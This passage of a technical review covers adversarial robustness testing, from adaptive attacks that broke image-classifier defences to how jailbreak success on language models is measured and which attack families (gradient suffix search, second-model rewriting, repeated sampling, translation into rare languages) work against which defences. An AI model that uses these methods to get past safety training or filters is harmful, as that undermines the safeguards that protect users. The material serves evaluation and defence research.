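Several groups have tried to get a tighter result than AutoAttack with less computation. Adaptive Auto Attack, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, is a form of PGD that changes in two ways as it runs. ("Adaptive" here means that the software adjusts itself to the model, not that a person has studied the defence.)

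The attack first learns where to start its searches. Before each search, it moves the picture in a direction that changes the network's outputs in a random combination, such as raising one class's score and lowering another's. After one round, it favours combinations similar to those that led to successful attacks. On several models, the best starting points *raised* the correct class's score, contrary to what an attacker would expect. Liu and colleagues suspect that those models mask their gradients.

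At each restart, it also ranks the remaining pictures by loss and drops those furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops grows with each restart, eventually reaching up to 97%. The remaining computation goes to pictures that it may still be able to cause to be misclassified.

Adaptive Auto Attack found lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 defended models, by 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. It saved less computation on four models for which AutoAttack had already found accuracy more than 20 points below the published figure. On those models, it used 1.4 to 2.7 times fewer forward passes. The largest difference in accuracy between the two attacks, 0.46 points, was also on one of those four.

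*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a method that automatically chooses which attacks to combine. Starting with an empty set, it repeatedly adds, from a pool of candidates, the attack and step count that fool the model on the most additional images per step. It stops when no candidate fools the model on any more images or when the set would exceed 1,000 steps.

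This greedy method is guaranteed to produce a set that breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many pictures as the best possible set from the same pool with the same number of steps. The guarantee holds because each new attack adds only the pictures that earlier ones missed, so an attack's contribution never increases as the set grows. It covers only the model and pictures used to build the set, so success on other defences has to be tested. An earlier system, Composite Adversarial Attack, chains attacks so that each starts from the previous one's result, but it works best with a separate search for every defence.

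AutoAE has one set of attacks for L-infinity bounds, built on a model that ranked only 49th on RobustBench, and another for a different measure of distance. Run without changes on 45 leading defences, the two sets did at least as well as AutoAttack and Composite Adversarial Attack on all but one, and on 29 they beat the best result then known. Most of these gains were a few hundredths of a percentage point. For example, AutoAE left the strongest CIFAR-10 model of the time with 66.53% accuracy under attack, compared with a previous best of 66.56%.

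A single attack may be enough for such models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack that searches directly for a misclassification instead of maximizing a surrogate loss. BETA needed no repeated restarts and gave about the same accuracy estimates as AutoAttack.

These results suggest that AutoAttack is already within a few tenths of a percentage point of what other general-purpose attacks can find on conventional defences. On these defences, its successors mainly save computation. They offer less protection than AutoAttack against masked gradients, because Adaptive Auto Attack relies on gradients throughout and AutoAE's pool of eleven candidate attacks included no gradient-free methods, such as Square Attack.

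## Writing an attack for a specific defence

A fixed test such as AutoAttack can't cover every component that a future defence might contain, so someone has to study how an unusual defence works and write an attack against it. Tramèr and colleagues provide the fullest guide to doing this. In 2020 they broke thirteen defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and recorded how they developed each attack, including attempts that failed. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported all thirteen results. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

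Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all of the thirteen defences they examined had been tested this way, although according to their notes at least three had not. Their own attacks used only well-known tools, so they concluded that designers were applying those tools badly.

### From a first reading to a working attack

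An evaluator starts with the paper's results, because implausible results often point to a fault, and then looks for the cause in the code. One defence combined many small classifiers, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every value by half the full scale. Tramèr and colleagues found that its code used a series of exponentials and logarithms that partly cancelled mathematically but caused severe rounding errors when computed. When they removed these operations and changed the loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each wrong class in turn from five random starting points.

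The next step is to guess why the designers' attack failed and which part of the defence matters most. One of the more complicated defences ran three networks for every class and added four terms to get each class's score. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one varied much between classes. An attack on that term alone reduced accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

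The evaluator then needs a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Another defence trained a separate network for each class to score how well a picture fits that class. It chose the class with the highest score and rejected the picture if that score was low. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the wrong ones score 2 and 1. If the attack raises every score by 4, its loss rises from 2 to 6, but the true class still has the highest score, so even an attack that maximised this loss perfectly could fail.

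Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and maximised its score minus the highest score of any other class. In the example, this difference stays at −3 when all the scores rise together, so the search does not favour such useless changes. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures. They had expected the defence to survive, but 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

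A good loss can still be hard to maximise, so the evaluator may also have to change the search method. PGD is the usual first choice. Against an ensemble of networks, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 7% with PGD. They then used an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and moves back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

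An evaluator's first guess is often only partly right, but the result helps them make a better one. One defence classified pictures by their distance from ten fixed points, one for each class. Its logits were unusually far apart, so Tramèr and colleagues divided them by a large constant, but this only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the usual loss and moved each picture directly towards a wrong class's point, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

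Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working. They added complexity only after something simpler had failed. One detector's original evaluation used an attack whose loss added up four goals, any of which could outweigh the others. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified picture, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that the detector accepted. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

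### Replacing a part that blocks the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) in 2018 to get around an operation that has no usable gradient. BPDA leaves the network's forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the operation with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss is the square of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6, and raising it to 0.63 makes no difference, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Rounding changes values only slightly, so BPDA can ignore it on the backward run. The slope of the loss at 0.6 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel. After four steps of 0.01 the pixel is at 0.66, the defence rounds it to 0.7, and the loss jumps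 from 0.36 to 0.49.

For a classifier f behind a cleaning step g that leaves pictures nearly unchanged, the approximation is:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned picture g(x)

Replacing g on the forward run as well would mean attacking the network without its defence. Athalye and colleagues found that this was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and much less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. It also needs a good approximation of g, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on operations that are far from smooth.

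### Averaging over randomness

*Expectation over Transformation* (EOT) began as a way to fool classifiers with physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier would label "rifle" from any angle. At each step of the search, they averaged the gradients over new random angles, distances and lighting conditions. The classifier labelled the finished turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in two.

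A defence that behaves randomly poses the same problem, since the attacker needs a picture that works for most random draws. If r stands for the defence's random choices, the attacker uses:

gradient of the average of f_r(x) ≈ (1/n) × (sum of the gradients of f_r(x) for n random draws of r)

For example, five draws might give slopes of +4, −1, +3, −2 and +1 for one pixel. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value, but an attack that used one draw at a time would lower it two times in five.

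An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step of the search. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied mixed each picture with random other pictures and averaged the network's answers. Its designers ran several attacks on each picture and averaged the finished adversarial examples, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead took the gradient through the whole mixing process at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had scored 42.5% under attack, so the mixing had added almost no robustness.

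### k-Winners-Take-All

In many networks, each layer passes on its positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, instead kept only the largest values in each layer, the top 10% in their main version. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, which disrupts every later layer and makes the output change abruptly. Xiao and colleagues intended this, and hoped to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

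They expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth approximation for the operation and thought the errors of any approximation would build up across layers. They also built adversarial examples on separately trained copies of the network. These did less damage than the gradient attacks, so the defence passed one of the usual checks for masked gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues thought this last test was weak. Examples built on one network often fail on another, even one with the same design, and the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. The designers had not tried any attack that searches by querying the defended network.

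Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss around individual pictures and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient gave only the slope of the current stretch, so they estimated the average slope over a much wider area, using 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps.

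Their text describes a black-box attack that compares the network's outputs at these points, but the printed formula averages gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the attack as averaging gradients. Comparing outputs fits their diagnosis better, because gradients taken on the flat stretches don't reflect the jumps between them.

Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training. An otherwise identical adversarially trained network, with the usual operation in each layer instead of k-Winners-Take-All, kept 43.6% accuracy under the attacks that Xiao and colleagues used. Adding k-Winners-Take-All therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

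AutoAttack left this defence with 18.50% accuracy, against a reported 52.4%. The hand-made attack left it with much less, but that gap may not mean AutoAttack is the weaker test, because the two attacks were run on different models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, while Croce and Hein attacked a DenseNet-121. Both networks had adversarial training, and the perturbation bounds were almost identical. The DenseNet that Croce and Hein downloaded may not be the one behind the 52.4%, since it classified 79.28% of unaltered pictures correctly and Xiao and colleagues had reported 81.6%.

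The attacks alone therefore don't explain the gap between 18.50% and 0.16%. Weak search explains a good part of it, since Croce and Hein's longer run of Square Attack brought the DenseNet's accuracy down to 8.0%. The hand-made attack also used far more computation. It tried 20,000 points per step for 100 steps, which meant running the network about two million times per picture, roughly 200 times as often as a full run of AutoAttack.

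### A detector that adds noise

The detector in *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, relies on the idea that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary pictures. It measures how far the predicted class leads every other class, then measures the average leads over many copies of the picture with random noise added. If any lead shrinks too much, the detector rejects the picture.

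Some invented numbers show why standard attacks get caught:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Made by PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Made by an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network becomes far too confident in the wrong class. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops at the boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. The designers also tried PGD with averaging over the noise. The resulting pictures withstood noise better, but the network was still abnormally confident in its classifications. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255.

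Tramèr and colleagues wanted an altered picture that looked ordinary to the network, with normal confidence and normal sensitivity to noise. They took an unaltered picture from another class and used PGD to make the altered picture's logits match it, minimising:

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

Here z gives the network's logits, x′ is the altered picture and x_t is the ordinary picture from the other class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered pictures. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. It ran more checks, so each one had to be more lenient to avoid rejecting too many ordinary pictures.

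When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught nothing. The detector's designers had averaged over the noise too, but with a loss that made the network too confident. The attack may work less well when the detector is added to an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to match another picture's logits on such networks. Tramèr and colleagues left that question open.

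### A defence that weakened adversarial training

ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classification. Its designers tested it thoroughly, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction, several black-box attacks, and two attacks of their own. Both of their own attacks did worse than PGD with BPDA, which suggests that neither suited the defence.

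The designers had repeated their attacks from many random starting points but had not averaged the gradient over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the reported results, then averaged over 40 random deletions at each step:

| ME-Net model | PGD with BPDA | With averaging added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same network with adversarial training but no ME-Net keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it at least eight points worse. This is probably because the designers had also used the weaker attack, PGD with BPDA but no averaging, to generate the training examples, much as had been done for thermometer encoding.

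Training on damaged and repaired pictures apparently gave ME-Net a little robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its ordinarily trained network directly, without the deletion and reconstruction, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. An undefended network would normally fall to about zero.

### Why an old attack is not adaptive

An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence. BPDA was adaptive in 2018 because Athalye and colleagues studied each defence and chose a suitable approximation for it. Running the attack unchanged on a new defence shows only whether that defence has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

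Copying is tempting because it takes little work. The robustness-testing library *advertorch v0.1* (2019) lets a tester apply BPDA in one line of code by treating the defence as if it left the picture unchanged. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this a "simplistic special case" of BPDA.

Tramèr and colleagues state the objection as an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) comes close to doing this. The paper's defence processes images in a way that deliberately breaks BPDA's assumption that processing leaves them nearly unchanged. Such a defence could well withstand the one-line version of BPDA, but an attacker could look for a better approximation.

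Testers still use the stock version. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) includes an "adaptive" attack that treats the whole purification process as if it did nothing, because computing the full gradient takes too much time and memory. This shortcut can greatly affect the result, as DiffPure's earlier 20-point drop under a full-gradient attack showed.

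Tramèr and colleagues recommend running older attacks as a check and putting the results in an appendix. The main results should come from attacks written for the defence.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues make a strong claim. They write that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively, "no matter how sophisticated". Their first reason is that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They list six recurring themes in their attacks:

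| Theme | Defences it applied to, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the important parts and target them | 6 |
| Change the goal to make the attack simpler | 6 |
| Use a loss that tracks success | 5 |
| Try different search methods | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

Their second reason is the no-free-lunch argument, and their third is AutoAttack's record. They note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the same defences, and that it only partly succeeded against two of the defences they broke completely. It also can't run directly on many of the other defences. At least five of the thirteen defences include a step that rejects suspicious inputs, and one of those five works on speech.

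The published figures support the comparison less clearly than this suggests. In Croce and Hein's results, AutoAttack reduced two of the four shared defences to zero or nearly zero accuracy. The other two are k-Winners-Take-All, where the networks differed, and ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues did not break completely either. On ME-Net, AutoAttack's fixed version for randomised defences did about as well as the hand-made attack, leaving 18.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 26.3% after adversarial training, compared with 15% and 32%. However, the models may not be identical, and Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images.

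The other two reasons are good arguments against relying on any *fixed* attack, but they don't rule out a program that studies a defence and chooses an attack to suit it, as a person does. The no-free-lunch argument applies equally to a finished hand-made attack, since a designer could build a defence to stop it. The thirteen attacks also came from a fairly small set of known techniques, which makes automation look more plausible, and later researchers have tried automating the process with AI agents.

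### Cost and comparison

Writing an attack by hand takes expert time and sometimes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained form of one ME-Net variant because training it would have taken about ten years on a single processor. They also stopped their attack on the defence that mixes images early, though they thought more steps or restarts would probably have lowered its accuracy further.

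Attacks written for a specific defence also make defences hard to compare. One defence may score higher than another only because its attackers had less time or a worse idea, and designers who test their own defences have a reason to stop looking for successful attacks too soon. AutoAttack's fixed settings make comparison easier.

Ranking many similar defences therefore requires a fixed test, while checking a particular claim requires an attack written for that defence. Running both takes more work, but an evaluator can then combine the two results for each picture and report the fixed test's score separately for comparison.

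## Measuring attack success on language models

It is easy to verify that an attack on an image classifier has succeeded, but there is no similarly simple check for language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and measure. Their co-authors Carlini and Tramèr spent years testing image defences.

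### What images supplied and text lacks

Limiting the change to each pixel to a bound such as 8/255 makes sense for images because it preserves the content, and therefore the correct answer. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the input was, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input and can use almost any text. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be a trivial way to break an image classifier. Not every input that produces harmful text matters, however, because asking a model to repeat a harmful passage gives the attacker nothing new.

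Searching for attacks is also harder with language models than with image classifiers. PGD can change pixel values slightly and follow a loss that measures the classifier's mistake. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words) with no small steps between them, and nobody has a formula for harm. Attackers therefore optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with a phrase of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, and cite 2024 evidence that people found stronger attacks than software did. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test.

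Prompt injection is easier to score because the attacker often wants one specific action, such as sending an email, and a tester can check whether the model sent it. But the tester needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, and there is still no limit on what text the attacker can write.

### Objections to this view

Some researchers see the change as healthy because jailbreaks are a real problem, whereas small pixel changes were always a toy one. Rando and colleagues reply that a decade of work has not solved even the toy problem, and that progress on jailbreaks, which are more vaguely defined, is unlikely without well-defined sub-problems. They want each paper to state its purpose, because a vague definition of harm may be good enough to demonstrate a real vulnerability but not to compare defences scientifically.

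Jailbreaks might also be easier to prevent than image misclassifications, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, not label every input correctly. But Rando and colleagues point out that dangerous knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Methods meant to detect harmful intent inside the model also resemble the detectors of adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

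A company might not need a guarantee if several layers of filtering make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complex, secret systems.

The remaining objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *JailMeter*, where they ran eleven jailbreaks on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer ones. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now fail more often, but think resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved. The *JailMeter* results cannot show whether it has, because developers may have trained the newer models to resist those eleven known attacks.

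### What counts as harm

The loosest definition of success counts any answer that isn't a refusal. Stricter definitions require the answer to break the developer's policy or to give the attacker useful help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much the definition matters. An earlier paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

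"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make answers worse by running 37 of them on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most often got other models to answer tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions.

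Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Its rate fell to 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers examined only translated the request back into English.

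Researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, count an answer as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This definition suits a developer checking whether refusal training holds up. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer, which suits someone estimating real danger. Under their definition, a low attack success rate can also mean that the model is weak. They found that smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks only because the models could not follow the complicated instructions.

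### Who judges, and with what error

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most testers use a model as the judge. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, was an early attempt to stop judges from rewarding empty answers. It scores each answer as:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and the score to 0. Otherwise, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them to get the score. For example, ratings of 4 and 5 become 0.75 and 1, which gives a score of 0.875.

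Souly and colleagues compared nine judging methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, and it tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order. Scores from StrongREJECT and from the classifier in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, averaged only 0.01 higher than the human ratings.

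Two years later, Schwinn and colleagues found much larger errors. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. Only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful (the paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, most of the four judges scored between 51% and 59%. Averaging their scores did not help much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

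However, people in that study labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which judges handle easily. The result therefore shows how accurate judges are on answers that look harmful, but gives little evidence of their accuracy on all answers. Poor accuracy on flagged answers is still a serious problem, because success rates are calculated by counting them. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

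Judges look much better on other data. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six of them on 400 labelled answers that included refusals. The three most accurate were JADES (92.3%), StrongREJECT (89.5%) and HarmBench (88.3%). JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, reached 95.2% on a second set, assembled by Huang and colleagues, of 330 answers without explicit refusals.

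Accuracy is a poor guide on that second set, since only 73 of its answers were successful jailbreaks. When Huang and colleagues tested existing judges on it, one reached 77.88% accuracy without identifying any of them. A judge's published accuracy also doesn't carry over when the judge runs on a different model. StrongREJECT's F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms, was 37.5% when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini and 85.0% when Mu ran it with a newer model trained not to refuse.

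Human labels are also an imperfect reference. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators agreed with each other on 76.0% of 288 answers, while a model judge agreed with one on 82.3% and the other on 81.2%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same models.

The judge also has to be separate from both the defence and the attack. An earlier version of the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a defence that runs the tester's own judge and blocks whatever it flags. That defence would get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge missed. An attack that uses the judge's score to guide its search may instead overstate its success, because it may find prompts that fool the judge rather than the model.

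### How many attempts

Suppose each try at a request has a 2% chance of success, and the tries are independent. All 100 tries fail with probability 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 87%. In general, for N tries with chance p each:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Real tries are rarely independent. Requests differ in difficulty, so a failure suggests that the request is a hard one and that the next try will probably fail too. The invented example below compares two sets of requests that both have an average success rate of 2% per try:

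| Tries per request | Every request has a 2% chance | A quarter have an 8% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 25% |

Many attacks also adapt each attempt to the model's earlier answers. The chance of success may rise over successive attempts, or stay low if the search gets stuck. A provider may notice the repeated attempts and block the account.

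Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for requests of different difficulty but still treat tries on the same request as independent. If the chances across requests follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), then for large N:

success rate ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α depend on the distribution. With α = 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the share of requests that still fail. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because it predicts that any request that failed all 100 tries will never succeed.

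The choice of distribution is debatable. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a similar curve, a power law, to repeated attacks, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), many requests never succeeded in 100 tries while others succeeded on nearly every one, a pattern that a single Beta distribution could not fit. It is therefore risky to predict success rates for far more tries than were run.

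The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, one that randomly changes the letters in a request and one that uses a trained model to write suffixes. The random changes did worse with one try but were ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.62% of requests, compared with 75.16% for the trained model.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks among Mu's 400 answers, the lowest rate of the six judges. At that rate, a judge whose errors were independent would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 99.7% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

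Nguyen and colleagues show both effects in an experiment without any jailbreak. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times in its original wording. A single try had succeeded on none of them. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, 50% by their model judge and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Researchers should therefore credit the design of an attack that uses 100 tries only if it beats 100 plain repeats.

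All of these figures count a request as broken if any try works, which suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability by requiring every try to work. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but would work on all ten only 35% of the time.

### Limits on the attacker

A limit on how attackers can alter text could give attackers and defenders a common problem to work on, as the 8/255 limit on pixel changes did for images. Rando and colleagues mention limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length or a few changes to a sentence, and note that researchers have mostly avoided such limits to study realistic attackers. These limits would exclude attacks that rely on very long inputs or reword the whole request.

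Another option is to limit how improbable the text may be, which is usually measured by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that a language model gives each token, on average, a probability of about 1 in 20. A limit would exclude the gibberish that automated searches often produce but allow role-play and persuasion in fluent prose. The most effective jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested used another language model to reword the request, so a limit might remove many weaker attacks and keep the strongest. It could also exclude legitimate inputs such as computer code or text in a rare language.

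Limits on computation apply to any kind of text, but testers have to decide what to count. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which also reports that judges can overstate success by up to 213%, gives nearly every attack 512 answers per request from the target model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks given the same number of answers can still use different amounts of computation, because some also run other models or compute gradients. An attacker can also spread a large initial cost over many requests. If finding an attack costs $1,000 and it works on 10,000 requests, each one costs ten cents. A computation limit also ignores human effort and the fact that anyone can copy a published jailbreak for free. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which at least shows how quickly a defence weakens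 as the budget grows.

### Usefulness and false refusals

A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. For image classifiers, accuracy on unaltered pictures reveals this kind of failure. Rando and colleagues note that no single task can measure how much usefulness a language model has lost, and that its usefulness depends on who is using it and for what.

A defence can make a model less useful, and a tester can measure this in at least two ways. One is to compare performance on ordinary tasks with and without the defence, since a defence may make answers vaguer or less accurate without causing any refusals. The other is to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how a poison affects the body. Tests that use only ordinary requests may miss most of these mistaken refusals.

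Even a small false refusal rate matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A less strict filter would block fewer harmless requests but let more attacks through. The attack success rate and the false refusal rate therefore have to be measured on the same version of the system at the same setting. Otherwise a developer could report a low attack success rate from a strict filter and a low false refusal rate from a lenient one.

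## Choosing a diverse set of attacks for language models

A tester who has chosen a set of harmful requests, a judge and an attack budget still has to decide which attacks to run. For image classifiers, testers can use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that tend to fail against different defenses. Testers of language models have far more kinds of attack to choose from and no agreed set.

### Six families of attack

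| Family | How it searches | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | Uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap | The target's internals, or those of a stand-in model | Heavy computation for each request |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps the best prompts from a pool, then recombines and alters them | The target's outputs, sometimes including token probabilities | Often hundreds of queries per request |
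| A second model | Reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt | Outputs only | Running the second model |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model by rewarding prompts that work | Outputs and a judge's scores | Expensive training, then cheap use |
| Repeated sampling | Sends many random variations and keeps any success | Outputs only | Many queries, which a provider may notice |
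| People | Try ideas and learn from the replies | Outputs only | Skilled time |

The families overlap. Many evolutionary searches, for example, start from prompts that people wrote.

Companies don't release the internals of their most capable models, so a tester can only run a gradient-guided search on an open model and send the resulting text to the closed one. This often works poorly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried it on GPT-4o with GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, and succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 7% when they repeated the plain requests the same number of times.

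An attack that relies on a second model needs no access to the target's internals, but *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) notes that its success often depends on how good the second model is and how much the target's replies reveal. Prompts shared online take almost no effort to reuse, but they go out of date. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one that worked on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and on none with Llama 3.

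### Evidence that one family is not enough

Until 2024, nobody could say which attacks worked best, because each team tested its own attacks differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. These papers had not standardised how long an answer the target model could write, which could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixed this length at 512 tokens and ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, using a new set of 510 harmful *behaviours* (tasks that an attacker wants the model to carry out). No attack worked well against every model and defence, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and found that success was still extremely uneven on newer models.

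Adding a defence can reverse the ranking of attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on up to nine models, then added eight defences, first one at a time and then all together. Five of the attacks show the pattern (average success rates):

| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA (random search from a hand-written prompt) | 87% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
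| GCG (gradients) | 57% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| PAIR (second model) | 64% | 56% | 64% | 16% |
| TAP (second model) | 65% | 59% | 65% | 19% |
| DrAttack (disguised wording) | 63% | 57% | 63% | 36% |

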